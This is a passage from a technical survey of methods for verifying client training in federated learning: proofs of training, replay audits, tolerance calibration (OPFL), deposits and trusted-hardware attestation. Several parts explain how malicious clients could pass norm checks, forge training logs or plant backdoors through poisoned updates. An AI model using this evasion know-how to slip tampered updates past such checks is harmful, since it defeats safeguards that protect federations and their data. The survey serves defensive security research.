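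Lesaignoux and colleagues address misconduct by the server, which may leave out updates or change their weights. In their system, clients publish commitments, and the server proves that it compared each update with the sum of all updates, excluded those below a similarity threshold, and averaged the rest correctly. The public does not learn whose updates were excluded or how many, so attackers get less feedback for tuning their updates. Under attack, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and making and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale tested. The system cannot replace secure aggregation because the server sees every update unencrypted.

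These designs differ most in which parties must be trusted. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) needs only one server, but that server must follow the protocol and hold clean data.

| System | What it checks | Main trust assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EIFFeL | Each hidden update against a public test | Fewer than a third of the checking clients lie |
| SLVR | Each hidden update on other clients' data | Most computing machines are honest |
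| PRoVeFL | Hidden updates with rules such as Krum | At least one server is honest |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol | The server's own filtering and averaging | The server may see all updates; at most half the clients are malicious |
| VFEFL | Encrypted models, with the help of clean data | The server follows the protocol; at least two clients are honest |

### A permitted update can come from anywhere

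None of these checks tests how the client computed its update. A free-rider that returns the model unchanged has an update of length 0, which is below any limit. A client can also pass by sending random numbers scaled down to fit the limit, and an attacker can reverse the sign of its honest update without changing its length.

In the masked example, suppose the server caps each client's product of update and count at 100, above the honest values of 50, 90 and 60. Client A can then enter −100, which reduces the total from the correct 200 to 50, and its proof would still be valid. If the cap applied only to the update, A could also inflate its count, so a sensible test has to cover both the update and the count.

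George, Mishra and Abidin (2026), in *PoCoFL*, also note that harmful updates can stay within a norm bound. Su and colleagues test RoFL, EIFFeL and RiseFL on such updates, which an attacker has adapted to pass, and compare the three systems with their own method of auditing by recomputation. A proof has to cover the computation itself to establish execution integrity.

### Proving the training itself

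In a proof of training, the client first commits to its data D and random seed r. It then proves that running the prescribed program T on the server's model w, with the committed data and seed, gives exactly the update u it submits. This removes the ambiguity in u = T(w, D, r) described earlier. The seed should come from someone else, or from a public source of randomness after the client has committed to its data. Otherwise the client could try thousands of seeds and keep the one that gives the update it prefers.

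The client has to express the whole program as a *circuit*, a list of equations that contain only additions and multiplications. For client A's single honest training step on the example x = 1, y = 1.5, the list is short:

| Operation | Equation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict | a = w · x | 1 |
| Find the error | b = a − y | −0.5 |
| Find the gradient | g = 2 · x · b | −1 |
| Take the step | w′ = w − 0.5 · g | 1.5 |

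The client proves that it knows values that satisfy all four equations and match its commitments, without revealing the values it wants to keep secret. To submit −3.5 instead of +0.5, A would need y = −2.5, but it has already committed to y = 1.5.

A checker can test all the equations together. Suppose a cheating prover leaves a discrepancy of e₁ in the first equation, e₂ in the second, and so on. After the prover has committed to all the values, the checker picks a random number z and tests whether e₁ + e₂z + e₃z² + … equals 0. If every equation holds, the sum is always 0. If any of the N equations fails, the sum is 0 for at most N − 1 values of z, out of an extremely large number of possible values. Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea so that checking takes much less work than training, although the prover still has to process every equation.

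### Why ordinary neural networks make awkward circuits

Neural networks contain many operations that are neither additions nor multiplications. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. This normally takes very little computation, but arithmetic that wraps around at a prime has no negative numbers. The client therefore has to prove each number's sign using binary digits, as with the norm. Training needs the sign again, because the gradient passes backwards only through units whose input was positive. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a specialised proof that covers ReLU in both the forward and backward passes.

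Smoother functions, such as the exponentials in a language model, cannot be written exactly using only additions and multiplications. A common solution is a *lookup table* that lists the function's output for every permitted input. Everyone agrees on the table in advance, and the client proves that each input-output pair it used appears there.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured proving times for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds in total. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1, accounted for 56% to 64% of that time because the model applies it to every pair of positions in the text. The layers of ordinary matrix multiplication, which hold most of the parameters, took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds.

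Comparisons require a lot of computation for a related reason. A normal program that compares 7,314 with 2,999 can stop after the first digit. A proof must not reveal where the program stopped, so it always has to process every digit, as Lesaignoux and colleagues explain.

Graphics processors also calculate with floating-point numbers, which consist of significant digits and an exponent. To add two of them, the processor shifts the digits of one until the exponents match, then adds and rounds. The shift depends on the data, so a circuit would have to allow for every possible shift at every addition. Most proof systems avoid this by using whole numbers with a fixed scale. At a scale of 100, 1.37 × 2.45 becomes 137 × 245 = 33,565. Dividing by 100 restores the scale and gives 335 with a remainder of 65. The client has to prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99.

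So the client proves a slightly different computation from the one a graphics processor normally runs. The difference matters more for training than for using a finished model. If the scale allows three decimal places, an update of 0.0004 rounds to zero, and a parameter that should have changed slowly over thousands of steps never changes. Finer scales solve this but need larger tables and longer range checks.

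### Minutes of proving for each step

Liang and colleagues compiled figures on the resource use of four earlier systems. Most of the figures come from the original papers, and the machines and tasks differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garg and co-authors (2023) | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus 62 to commit | 30 seconds |
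| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours, as the checker stays online |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, for images | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, for images | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |

Checking a proof takes almost no computation in the last two systems, and the proofs are small, at 9 kilobytes and 1.63 megabytes, so a server could easily verify thousands of clients. Producing the proofs takes the clients much longer. At Kaizen's speed, client A would need about 12 hours to prove its 50 steps, and client C about three days for its 300. Google's keyboard model, which is smaller, completed a round every 2.4 minutes on average. A consortium of hospitals that trains a small model once a month might accept such delays, but a phone could not finish the work overnight.

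Once training is over, the client knows every intermediate value, so it does not have to prove the steps in the order they happened. Sun and colleagues use this to combine the proofs for different layers and steps, which reduces the waiting. They say that zkDL was the first proof of deep learning training to work for networks with around a million parameters.

*ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a system for decentralised training, lets participants send an update immediately and prove it later while they continue training. A missing or failed proof triggers a challenge after a grace period of two epochs. Deferring proofs removes the delay only if proving keeps up with training. If each step takes a second to compute and 15 minutes to prove, the backlog after 50 steps is about half a day. Other participants may also have built on a false update by the time its proof fails.

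Liang and colleagues leave the training steps out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses some test text, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to the test. The trainer then proves how well the committed model predicts the text. The proving time does not depend on how long training ran, and came to 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This figure is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

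This test would be more informative to a federated server than a norm check. The client could prove that its model predicts the auditor's text better than the model it received does, so a free-rider that returned the model unchanged would fail. But because the proof covers only the result of training, it would not establish the execution claim. A client could pass with a model it had trained on someone else's data or with the wrong settings. The test would also miss a backdoor that the auditor's text did not trigger.

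### Proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model

Proofs have advanced much further for *inference*, the use of a finished model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this exact model produced a given reply. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's openly available model with 400 billion parameters.

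*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens (word pieces) per second on a single H100, a graphics processor for data centres. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) adds that requests are limited to 1,024 tokens and that the speed depends on proving many requests together. It falls to 17 tokens per second when requests are proved one at a time.

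The team also wrote a checking program in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. A faster program for daily use gave the same result as the Lean program on every test proof. The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

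An overhead of 72 times is high, but a bank or a regulator could accept it for selected requests. Training is harder to prove than inference. It adds a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much calculation as the forward pass used in inference, and then an update to the weights. FlashProve also gains much of its speed because each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and a batch of training examples would together use many more. Its test also used weights stored in 4 bits, which can take only 16 values, far too few to record small training steps.

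Committing to the weights may be the greatest difficulty. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to do this, which hardly matters when one commitment covers about 16 million requests. In training, however, the weights change at every step. Suppose client C trained this model for 300 steps, on batches of ten texts with 1,024 tokens each. Proving the forward passes would take about 8 hours on one H100 at full speed, and the backward passes might bring the total to a day. Committing to the new weights after every step would add another eight days. C could avoid most of that time by freezing the large model and training only a small add-on, since the frozen weights would need only one commitment. The update would also be small, which makes this the most plausible route to proofs of training for large language models.

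### Whose data did the client commit to?

Even a perfect proof of training would establish only the execution claim, not the ownership or truth claims. George and colleagues state that a proof in their system concerns the data a client committed to and does not show that these data are genuine or representative.

The PoCoFL framework lets a federation write its own rules, or *policies*, and has each participant prove that it follows them. In one example, a group of hospitals checks whether each contribution reaches an agreed quality on the hospital's own data, and whether a model that learns a new disease still recognises the old ones. Proving such a condition can take much less computation than proving every training step, because the computation needed depends on the policy. The server also proves that it used each recorded contribution exactly once. Anyone who holds the public records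 can repeat the checks later, which could help hospitals document how they trained a medical model when the relevant duties under the European Union's AI Act take effect in August 2028.

A client can easily satisfy a policy about quality on its own data by choosing convenient data. The federation can make this harder by registering a commitment to each client's data set when the client joins, so that all later proofs refer to the same records. If the commitment also fixes the number of records, client A cannot claim 100 examples in one round and 1,100 in the next. It can still register 1,000 invented patients when it joins, and honest hospitals need a way to add new patients that doesn't also let dishonest clients add invented ones.

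George and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures, which tie records to a source outside the client. For example, a laboratory could sign every blood result with a secret key. The hospital would then prove that each record in its committed data set carries a valid signature from an accredited laboratory, without revealing the records or the signatures. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend this kind of signed data, which would stop a hospital from fabricating results or training on a public data set instead of its own.

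Signatures do not stop a hospital from leaving out inconvenient patients or entering the same signed record ten times, unless the policy also requires a complete list and unique record numbers. They protect diagnoses even less, because doctors usually add those after the laboratory has signed. A valid signature on a blood result shows that the laboratory issued it, but the blood may have come from a different patient if a nurse put the wrong name on the tube.

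## Can a sample of a client's work be run again and compared?

Repeating a training step takes about as much computation as the step itself, whereas proving one cryptographically can take minutes. Repeating all of them would still double the work. A *replay audit* therefore repeats only a small random sample of a client's steps and relies on penalties to deter cheating in the rest. For client A, which trains for 50 steps, an audit could run like this:

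1. Before training, A publishes a commitment to its 100 examples and to the random seed, which together determine the batch for every step.
2. A trains and publishes a commitment to the model after each step. The last one has to match the update it submits.
3. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check, say 17 and 42.
4. For each of these steps, A hands over the starting model and the batch. The auditor checks them against the commitments and repeats the step.
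5. The auditor compares its result with the one A committed to. If the two differ by more than an agreed tolerance, the server rejects the update and A pays a penalty.

If A knew the sample in advance, it would compute only steps 17 and 42 honestly. If it had committed only to its results, it could look for data that explained an invented result. If it had committed only to its data, it could send the server a false update and show the auditor a correct one. Zhang and Yu describe an early system, TrustFL, in which clients must declare which rounds they have completed before they learn whether the server will check them. TrustFL also prescribes different data for every round so that a client cannot pass off an old model as new work.

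If client A fakes 25 of its 50 steps, an audit of two random steps has a 1 − (25/50 × 24/49), or about 76%, chance of catching it. If A fakes only one step, the chance is 4%. A small sample is therefore much more likely to catch a client that fakes many steps to avoid work than one that fakes a single step as sabotage.

### Giving the same work to several machines

If the data are not secret, the server can give the same batch to several machines and compare their answers, as in DRACO, a scheme for training in data centres. To outvote s Byzantine machines, the server must send each batch to 2s + 1 machines, so tolerating one triples the work and tolerating five multiplies it by eleven. In return, the server gets the exact honest gradient, without the errors that a median or trimmed mean introduces.

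With only two machines per batch, a mismatch shows that one of them is wrong but not which. In *SENTINEL* (2026), 320 machines trained a language model together, with 160 repeating the work of the other 160. Comparing their results exposed every attack tested, but the duplication halved the network's training speed.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) settle such a mismatch with very little extra computation. Several of them work at Gensyn, a company that builds a network for renting out computing power. Two machines run the same training, and a referee with far too little computing power to train the model decides between them. The referee decides correctly as long as at least one machine is honest.

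Suppose the training takes 8,000 steps. Each machine sends the referee a hash, a short fingerprint, of its model every 400 steps. If the hashes match at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800, the machines first diverged between those steps. Both machines rerun those 400 steps and report a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the first mismatch occurred and report a hash after every step. Each machine has rerun 420 steps, or about 5% of the training, and the referee has found a step that both machines started with the same model and finished with different ones.

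A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each machine lists them in order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the machines disagree about which operation to perform or about its inputs, the referee can resolve the dispute from the records. If they disagree only about the output, the referee repeats that one operation, which needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

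In Verde, the referee will accept a false result if both machines are dishonest. Verde also at least doubles the total work. Both machines need the data, so Verde can't be used for federated learning unless clients share theirs.

### Spot checks on a training log

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check that needs only one trainer. The trainer saves its model at regular intervals and records which examples it used at each step, along with signatures of those examples so that it cannot make up suitable data later. An auditor then picks some stretches of the log, reruns the training from one saved model to the next, and accepts the result if its distance from the recorded model is below a tolerance δ.

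To save work, the auditor repeats only the stretches of training in which the model changed most. Honest steps tend to be small, so a forger who jumps from one model to another should stand out. Client C has 600 examples and makes five passes of 60 steps each. If it saves its model every 10 steps and the auditor repeats the 10 steps with the largest change in each pass, the auditor repeats 50 of the 300 steps, or a sixth of the work. But each pass shuffles the data, so the audited batches mostly contain different records. By Jia and colleagues' formula, the auditor would see about 360 of the 600 examples, or 60% of the hospital's patients.

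Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training. Later research disproved this. Arun and colleagues cite successful attacks, as does *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). One weakness is the tolerance, δ. Thudi and colleagues point out that repeating a log shows only that it is plausible, and that several different models may lie within the permitted distance. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few updates, which would let a forger shift every saved model by about one ordinary training step. The choice of stretches is also predictable, so a forger could compute the largest changes honestly and invent smaller ones for the rest.

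Drawing the stretches at random removes the second weakness. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does this and also avoids storing large numbers of models. At every step, the software records a fingerprint of the model, computed by multiplying each weight matrix by fixed random directions. Changing only a few parameters almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so a cheater would have to alter many at once, which a replay detects more easily. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, fingerprinting made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

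The replays run on the trainer's own machine, so the data can stay there. But because the trainer controls that machine, the method needs a trustworthy component on it. In the practical version, this is an obfuscated program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption when the trainer has full control of the computer.

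### Why honest re-runs give different numbers

An auditor could set the tolerance to zero if honest computers always agreed, but they do not, because the result of a floating-point addition depends on the order of the numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again also gives 100.
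- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8. Adding it to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real machines keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Each entry in a gradient is a sum of many products, and a graphics processor divides such sums among its cores. Processor models with different numbers of cores divide the sums differently. According to Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeating a matrix multiplication on the same processor usually gives exactly the same result, but processing a different number of examples at once can change it. Training also includes a few operations that commonly add numbers in whatever order the cores finish,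 so even the same machine may not produce exactly the same result twice.

These differences grow during training because each step starts from the slightly different result of the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on three types of graphics processor with the same software, data order and random seed, and the models moved steadily further apart. An auditor can keep the differences small by starting from the client's own committed models and repeating single steps instead of the whole run.

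### Identical arithmetic or a measured tolerance?

Srivastava and colleagues eliminate the differences by calculating with more digits than they need and rounding after every layer of the network. The processors' results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually makes them identical. It fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. For example, if one machine computes 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

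This gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three types of processor, for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones, so it has to store many more. For the language model, these records took about 20 megabytes per step, or 6 gigabytes for 300 steps. A dishonest trainer could record false rounding decisions, but this would only let it choose among models that differ by rounding.

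Verde relies on software that performs the additions in a fixed order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a processor can still compute many entries at once while following that order within each. With this software, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on a large data-centre processor and 374% longer on a smaller one. The software supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor, while large models usually train at lower precision on many processors.

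Both methods make it almost impossible for a cheater to change results undetected, but they require everyone to use special software. The alternative is to work out how much honest results can differ and accept anything within that range. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of setting the range for each operation in a network. The first calculates the largest rounding error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow. The second uses differences measured between honest runs on four types of graphics processor, and for language models it gave a range 100 to 1,000 times narrower.

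The calculated limits left enough room for attackers who knew them to change the output of an 8-billion-parameter language model in up to 2.4% of attempts. With measured limits, the check rejected no honest results and no attack succeeded, even when Yao and colleagues made the limits three times looser.

TAO checks the use of finished models, as does most work of this kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, discusses recomputation only as a check on a model's outputs and lists assurance of training as a subject for future research.

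### Replaying a step without seeing the data

OPFL, by Su and colleagues, four of whom also wrote TAO, applies a measured tolerance to federated training. A committee repeats the client's step inside MPC, so its members never see the data. The committee's arithmetic differs from the client's graphics processor's, so even an honest client's result never matches the committee's exactly.

Before training starts, the verifier runs some honest steps both ways and records how far apart the two gradients are for every parameter. It then finds the *quantiles* of these differences, which are the values that given percentages of them stay below (50% for the median). OPFL uses 21 quantiles, from 2% to 98%, as well as the largest difference. It sets a limit for each by taking the highest value from any of the honest steps and multiplying it by a safety factor, usually 3 or 4. Each quantile has one limit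 for absolute differences and another for differences relative to the size of the gradient, but the largest difference has only an absolute limit.

Here is a small example with five parameters, two calibration steps and a safety factor of 3. The differences are in millionths.

| | Differences, sorted | Median | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest step 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Honest step 2 | 1, 1, 4, 5, 7 | 4 | 7 |
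| Limit (highest value × 3) | | 12 | 27 |
| Suspicious update | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |

The suspicious update would pass a test that checked only the largest difference, but its median difference is too high. An honest client's rounding errors are mostly small with a few larger ones, and an attacker has to match that whole pattern.

Each client pays a deposit and publishes a commitment to its training inputs. In every round it trains, commits to its gradient, and secret-shares the gradient among the committee members. The committee checks every gradient against its commitment and then draws the random sample. Each sampled client then secret-shares the batch it used. The committee confirms that the batch belongs to the committed data, repeats the training step, and compares the two gradients with the limits. The members learn only whether the client passed. They add the same shares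 they checked to the sum of all updates, so the client cannot swap in a different gradient afterwards.

Su and colleagues describe clients that take one step per round. They say the method extends to several steps if the client also commits to the intermediate models. Client C would then need to publish 300 commitments per round.

Calibration needs enough honest steps. With BERT, an older language model, limits based on 20 steps wrongly rejected 32.4% of honest steps when the texts were twice as long as those used for calibration, and limits based on 50 steps wrongly rejected 4.1%. Limits based on 100 steps rejected no honest steps with longer texts, another data set or another type of graphics processor, so Su and colleagues chose 100 as the standard.

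### How OPFL performed under attack

Su and colleagues tested OPFL on LeNet, a small image network (431,000 parameters), and on two language models, BERT (110 million) and Qwen3 (600 million). They trained all of LeNet but only small add-ons to the last two layers of the language models. Over 2,000 steps per model, they replaced a fifth of the gradients with false ones. Some were old gradients that a free-rider might reuse, and others had the wrong sign, came from wrong labels or were 5 to 10 times too large. No attack succeeded, and OPFL rejected no honest steps.

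None of the 1,600 honest steps was rejected, but the false rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. If every rejection cost a client its deposit, an honest client that went through ten audits could have up to about a 2% chance of losing it.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the rule and searched for a change to the gradient that would pass the check and make the model fail on an example it would otherwise have got right. Su and colleagues compared OPFL with the rules that RoFL, EIFFeL and RiseFL use to limit the size of updates, and designed a separate attack for each. The table gives the highest success rate across all attack strengths.

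| Check | LeNet | BERT | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| RoFL, limit on overall length | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| RoFL, limit on the largest entry | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| EIFFeL, limit on distance from a reference | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
| RiseFL, randomised limit on length | 98.0% | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| OPFL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size limits did so much worse because they have to allow every honest gradient, whatever the client's data. OPFL compares the gradient with the correct result for one particular batch, so it only has to allow for rounding errors. This comparison won't flag an honest client for having rare data, because the committee repeats the step on the same data.

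The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other systems. Su and colleagues tested only those systems' acceptance rules and set each limit at the largest value seen in 100 honest steps. A tighter limit would have stopped more attacks but also affected some honest updates. The attacks also aimed to cause only a single wrong prediction. The weakest ones changed the gradient by 1% of its length and failed even without a check, so the test provides little evidence about whether many tiny changes could add up over a long run.

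The 0% in the table also assumes that the committee audits every update. In practice it would audit only a few, because MPC is slow. For 5,000 steps of a LeNet with 62,000 parameters and one example per step, Su and colleagues estimate 1,920 seconds if the committee repeats them all and 19.5 seconds if it repeats 1%. They estimate 12,190 seconds for the faster version of ZKSL, which proves training cryptographically.

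They extrapolated the ZKSL figure from the original paper, which used different hardware, and estimated their own from measurements. The times also leave out communication, which is often the slowest part of MPC. The times fall almost exactly in proportion to the audit rate, leaving only about 0.3 seconds for the work the committee does whether or not it audits a step. That seems too little to check 5,000 gradients against their commitments inside MPC. Auditing less does save time, but a complete system would probably save less than these figures suggest.

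OPFL also needs a trustworthy committee. The tests used three parties that were curious about the data but followed the protocol. Committee members who did not follow it might approve false updates or make honest clients lose their deposits, and if enough of them colluded, they could reconstruct a patient's record.

### How large a deposit deters cheating?

Suppose client A skips training in 100 of 1,000 rounds, and the committee audits each round with a probability of 1%. The committee audits none of the 100 skipped rounds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it catches A with a probability of 63%.

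Let the computation that A saves be worth 1 unit and let the deposit be S. If A cheats, it gains 1 and loses 0.634 · S on average. Su and colleagues also allow for a 1% chance that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake over the whole run, so honesty has an average cost of 0.01 · S. Cheating is the worse choice if

1 − 0.634 · S < −0.01 · S, that is, if S > 1 / (0.634 − 0.01) ≈ 1.60

Su and colleagues add a margin of 10%, which gives a deposit of 1.76.

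| Audit rate | Chance of catching 100 skipped rounds | Deposit needed | Chance of catching one false round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63.4% | 1.76 | 1% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 1.12 | 5% |
| 10% | 99.997% | 1.11 | 10% |

Against this kind of free-rider, a 1% audit rate needs a deposit only about 60% larger than a 10% rate does. But this depends on how many rounds the client skips. If A skipped all 1,000, it would save 10 units, far more than the 1.76 it would lose. The server therefore has to expel a client after its first failed audit, or demand a new deposit. With immediate expulsion, an audit would catch A after about 100 rounds on average, when it had saved only about 1 unit.

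The deposit fails as a deterrent if the client wants to do harm. Suppose 100 rounds of computation cost $10, so the deposit is $17.60, and planting a backdoor with one false update is worth $1,000 to the attacker. At a 1% audit rate, the update gets through with a probability of 99%. The attacker's average gain is 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $17.60, or about $990. If V is the value of the attack and p the audit rate, the attack is unprofitable only if

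S > V · (1 − p) / p

For V = $1,000 and p = 1%, the deposit would have to exceed $99,000. Every honest client would have to deposit the same amount, and if each had a 1% chance of losing it by mistake, its expected loss would be $990. Auditing half of all rounds would reduce the deposit to $1,000, but the committee would then repeat half of the training inside MPC. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may gain more than the computation it saves and that this gain is hard to estimate. They recommend choosing the deposit conservatively.

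A deposit does not deter an attacker who would be risking someone else's money, such as an intruder who has taken over a hospital's computers. Deposits are also impractical for phones, because owners are unlikely to pay one to help improve a keyboard, and a phone that takes part only once faces a single small chance of an audit.

Limiting the size of updates helps here because it forces an attacker to cheat in more rounds. In the earlier example of cars in front of striped backgrounds, the attacker needed 20 rounds to move one parameter by 2. An audit rate of 1% would give an 18% chance of catching it before it finished, and a rate of 10% would give an 88% chance. These figures apply only if the attacker invents its updates. An attacker that trains faithfully on mislabelled pictures would pass every audit and keep its deposit.

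## Can trusted hardware vouch for a client or take over its work?

A committee that repeats a client's training steps inside MPC is slow, and its members have to be trustworthy. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, can replace the committee. A hospital can run the training program in a TEE on its own records without showing them to anyone, and a distant server can rely on the result as long as it trusts the chip's maker.

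### How a chip vouches for a program

The server's evidence is an *attestation*, a certificate in which the hardware states which code is running. As Takagi and Hasegawa explain in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), it typically contains a hash of the code, some data from the program itself, and a signature whose key the chip's maker endorses. For client A, a round could run like this:

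1. The server publishes the training program and its hash. It sends A the current model and a random number for this round.
2. A's processor loads the program into the protected area and measures it, which means that it computes a hash of the code.
3. The program trains on A's data and produces the update of +0.5.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hash of the code, the random number and a hash of the update.
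5. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the code is the published program, and that the random number and the update match the report. Only then does it use the update.

If A changes a line of the program, the hash of the code changes. If A sends −3.5 instead of +0.5, the update no longer matches the report. The random number prevents A from reusing last round's report. A complete system must also measure the software that the program runs on. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the measurement starts with the firmware and continues through the operating system to the application.

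A valid report supports the execution claim but not the ownership or truth claims, because the program trains on whatever data A supplies. The report can include a fingerprint of the data set, but as with a proof of training, only signatures added at the source would show where the records came from.

### Training inside the client's machine

Intel designed its federated learning framework, OpenFL, to run in SGX, the TEE in its server processors. As Daly and colleagues describe the setup, a TEE on the server checks which code ran in each client's TEE before using the client's update. This should stop clients from altering updates, and it also hides the model's design from them. *OpenFL* (2021) claims near-native speed and enough memory for large models, but only for central processors. Large models usually train on much faster graphics processors, which SGX does not protect. *Towards TEE-Certified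 DP* (2026) says full-scale training inside a TEE like SGX is often impractical.

Intel's Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include SGX, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). Federations that rely on SGX will have to move to a newer technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) instead of a single program.

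TrustFL, which Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants*, has the client train on an ordinary graphics processor and then uses a program in the client's TEE to verify the work. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports that this is 10 to 100 times faster than training entirely inside the TEE. According to Zhang and Yu, the server checks the signatures of randomly selected clients in each round.

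A TEE can perform a replay audit on the client's own machine by repeating only a sample of the training steps. The records stay on that machine, and the audit doesn't need MPC. But a small sample will still probably miss a single false step, and the TEE has to tolerate rounding differences. Zhang and Muhr conclude from a theoretical analysis in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* that a few tests are enough to keep clients honest. They assume that clients are economically rational, so their result doesn't cover an attacker who would gain more from one false update than it could lose.

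Newer data-centre hardware removes much of the speed problem, because Nvidia's H100 graphics processor supports a TEE that spans the central and graphics processors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller device, the cheap Raspberry Pi computer, in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. Their system, Sentinel (unrelated to the SENTINEL of the previous section), runs training outside the TEE, while a recorder inside it logs the order in which parts of the program run and any instruction that changes the weights, gradients or other important values. The TEE signs this log together with the update, and the server compares the log with the expected sequence.

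Recording made training 9% to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server took less than 7 milliseconds to check a report. In the tests, attackers redirected the program to malicious code or replaced its results, and none of their backdoors worked. The log is designed to expose these violations, so the tests show little about other attacks. Sentinel also relies on privileged software to protect the monitoring, so it suits a device that an outsider has partly compromised better than one whose owner wants to cheat and can replace the operating system.

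### A signed record of every step

Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *ExclaveFL*, a system they earlier called VerifiableFL, that most attestations describe a program only when it starts, so they do not show which data it later read or what it produced. Many systems also rely on secrets in protected memory, such as the key for an encrypted connection to the server. If client A extracts that key, it can send −3.5 over a connection the server already trusts.

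Guo and colleagues therefore propose the *exclave*, a protected area that prevents tampering but does not have to prevent spying. Its only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. After every task, the exclave produces a signed record with hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. For one round with clients A, B and C, the records might look like this:

| Task | Inputs | Output |
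| --- | --- | --- |
| A's training | Model 7, A's data set | Update a |
| B's training | Model 7, B's data set | Update b |
| C's training | Model 7, C's data set | Update c |
| Averaging | Updates a, b, c | Mean m |
| Changing the model | Model 7, mean m | Model 8 |

An auditor links two records when an output of one matches an input of the other. If A replaces its update after training, the averaging record contains an input that matches no training record's output. If A changes its data set between rounds, the hash of the data changes. The auditor would also notice if the server left out B's update. Unlike robust aggregation, which needs an honest majority, this check works with any number of dishonest participants.

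In tests with four clients on protected virtual machines, the system trained 5% to 11% more slowly than one without protection. Ordinary TEEs alone accounted for a slowdown of 1% to 7%. Checking artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. These overheads are much smaller than those of cryptographic proofs of training, but the clients need suitable server hardware.

In their tests, Guo and colleagues emulated the security processor in software on the main processor, where an attacker has a better chance of spying on the signing key. They did not test true exclaves, which require changes to AMD's firmware. A record proves only that *at least one* run of the program produced the stated output, so it seems a client could train several times with different random numbers and submit the result it prefers, unless the program fixes the seed. A data set that A poisoned before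 training would also pass, because Guo and colleagues do not try to detect this.

### What phone platforms vouch for

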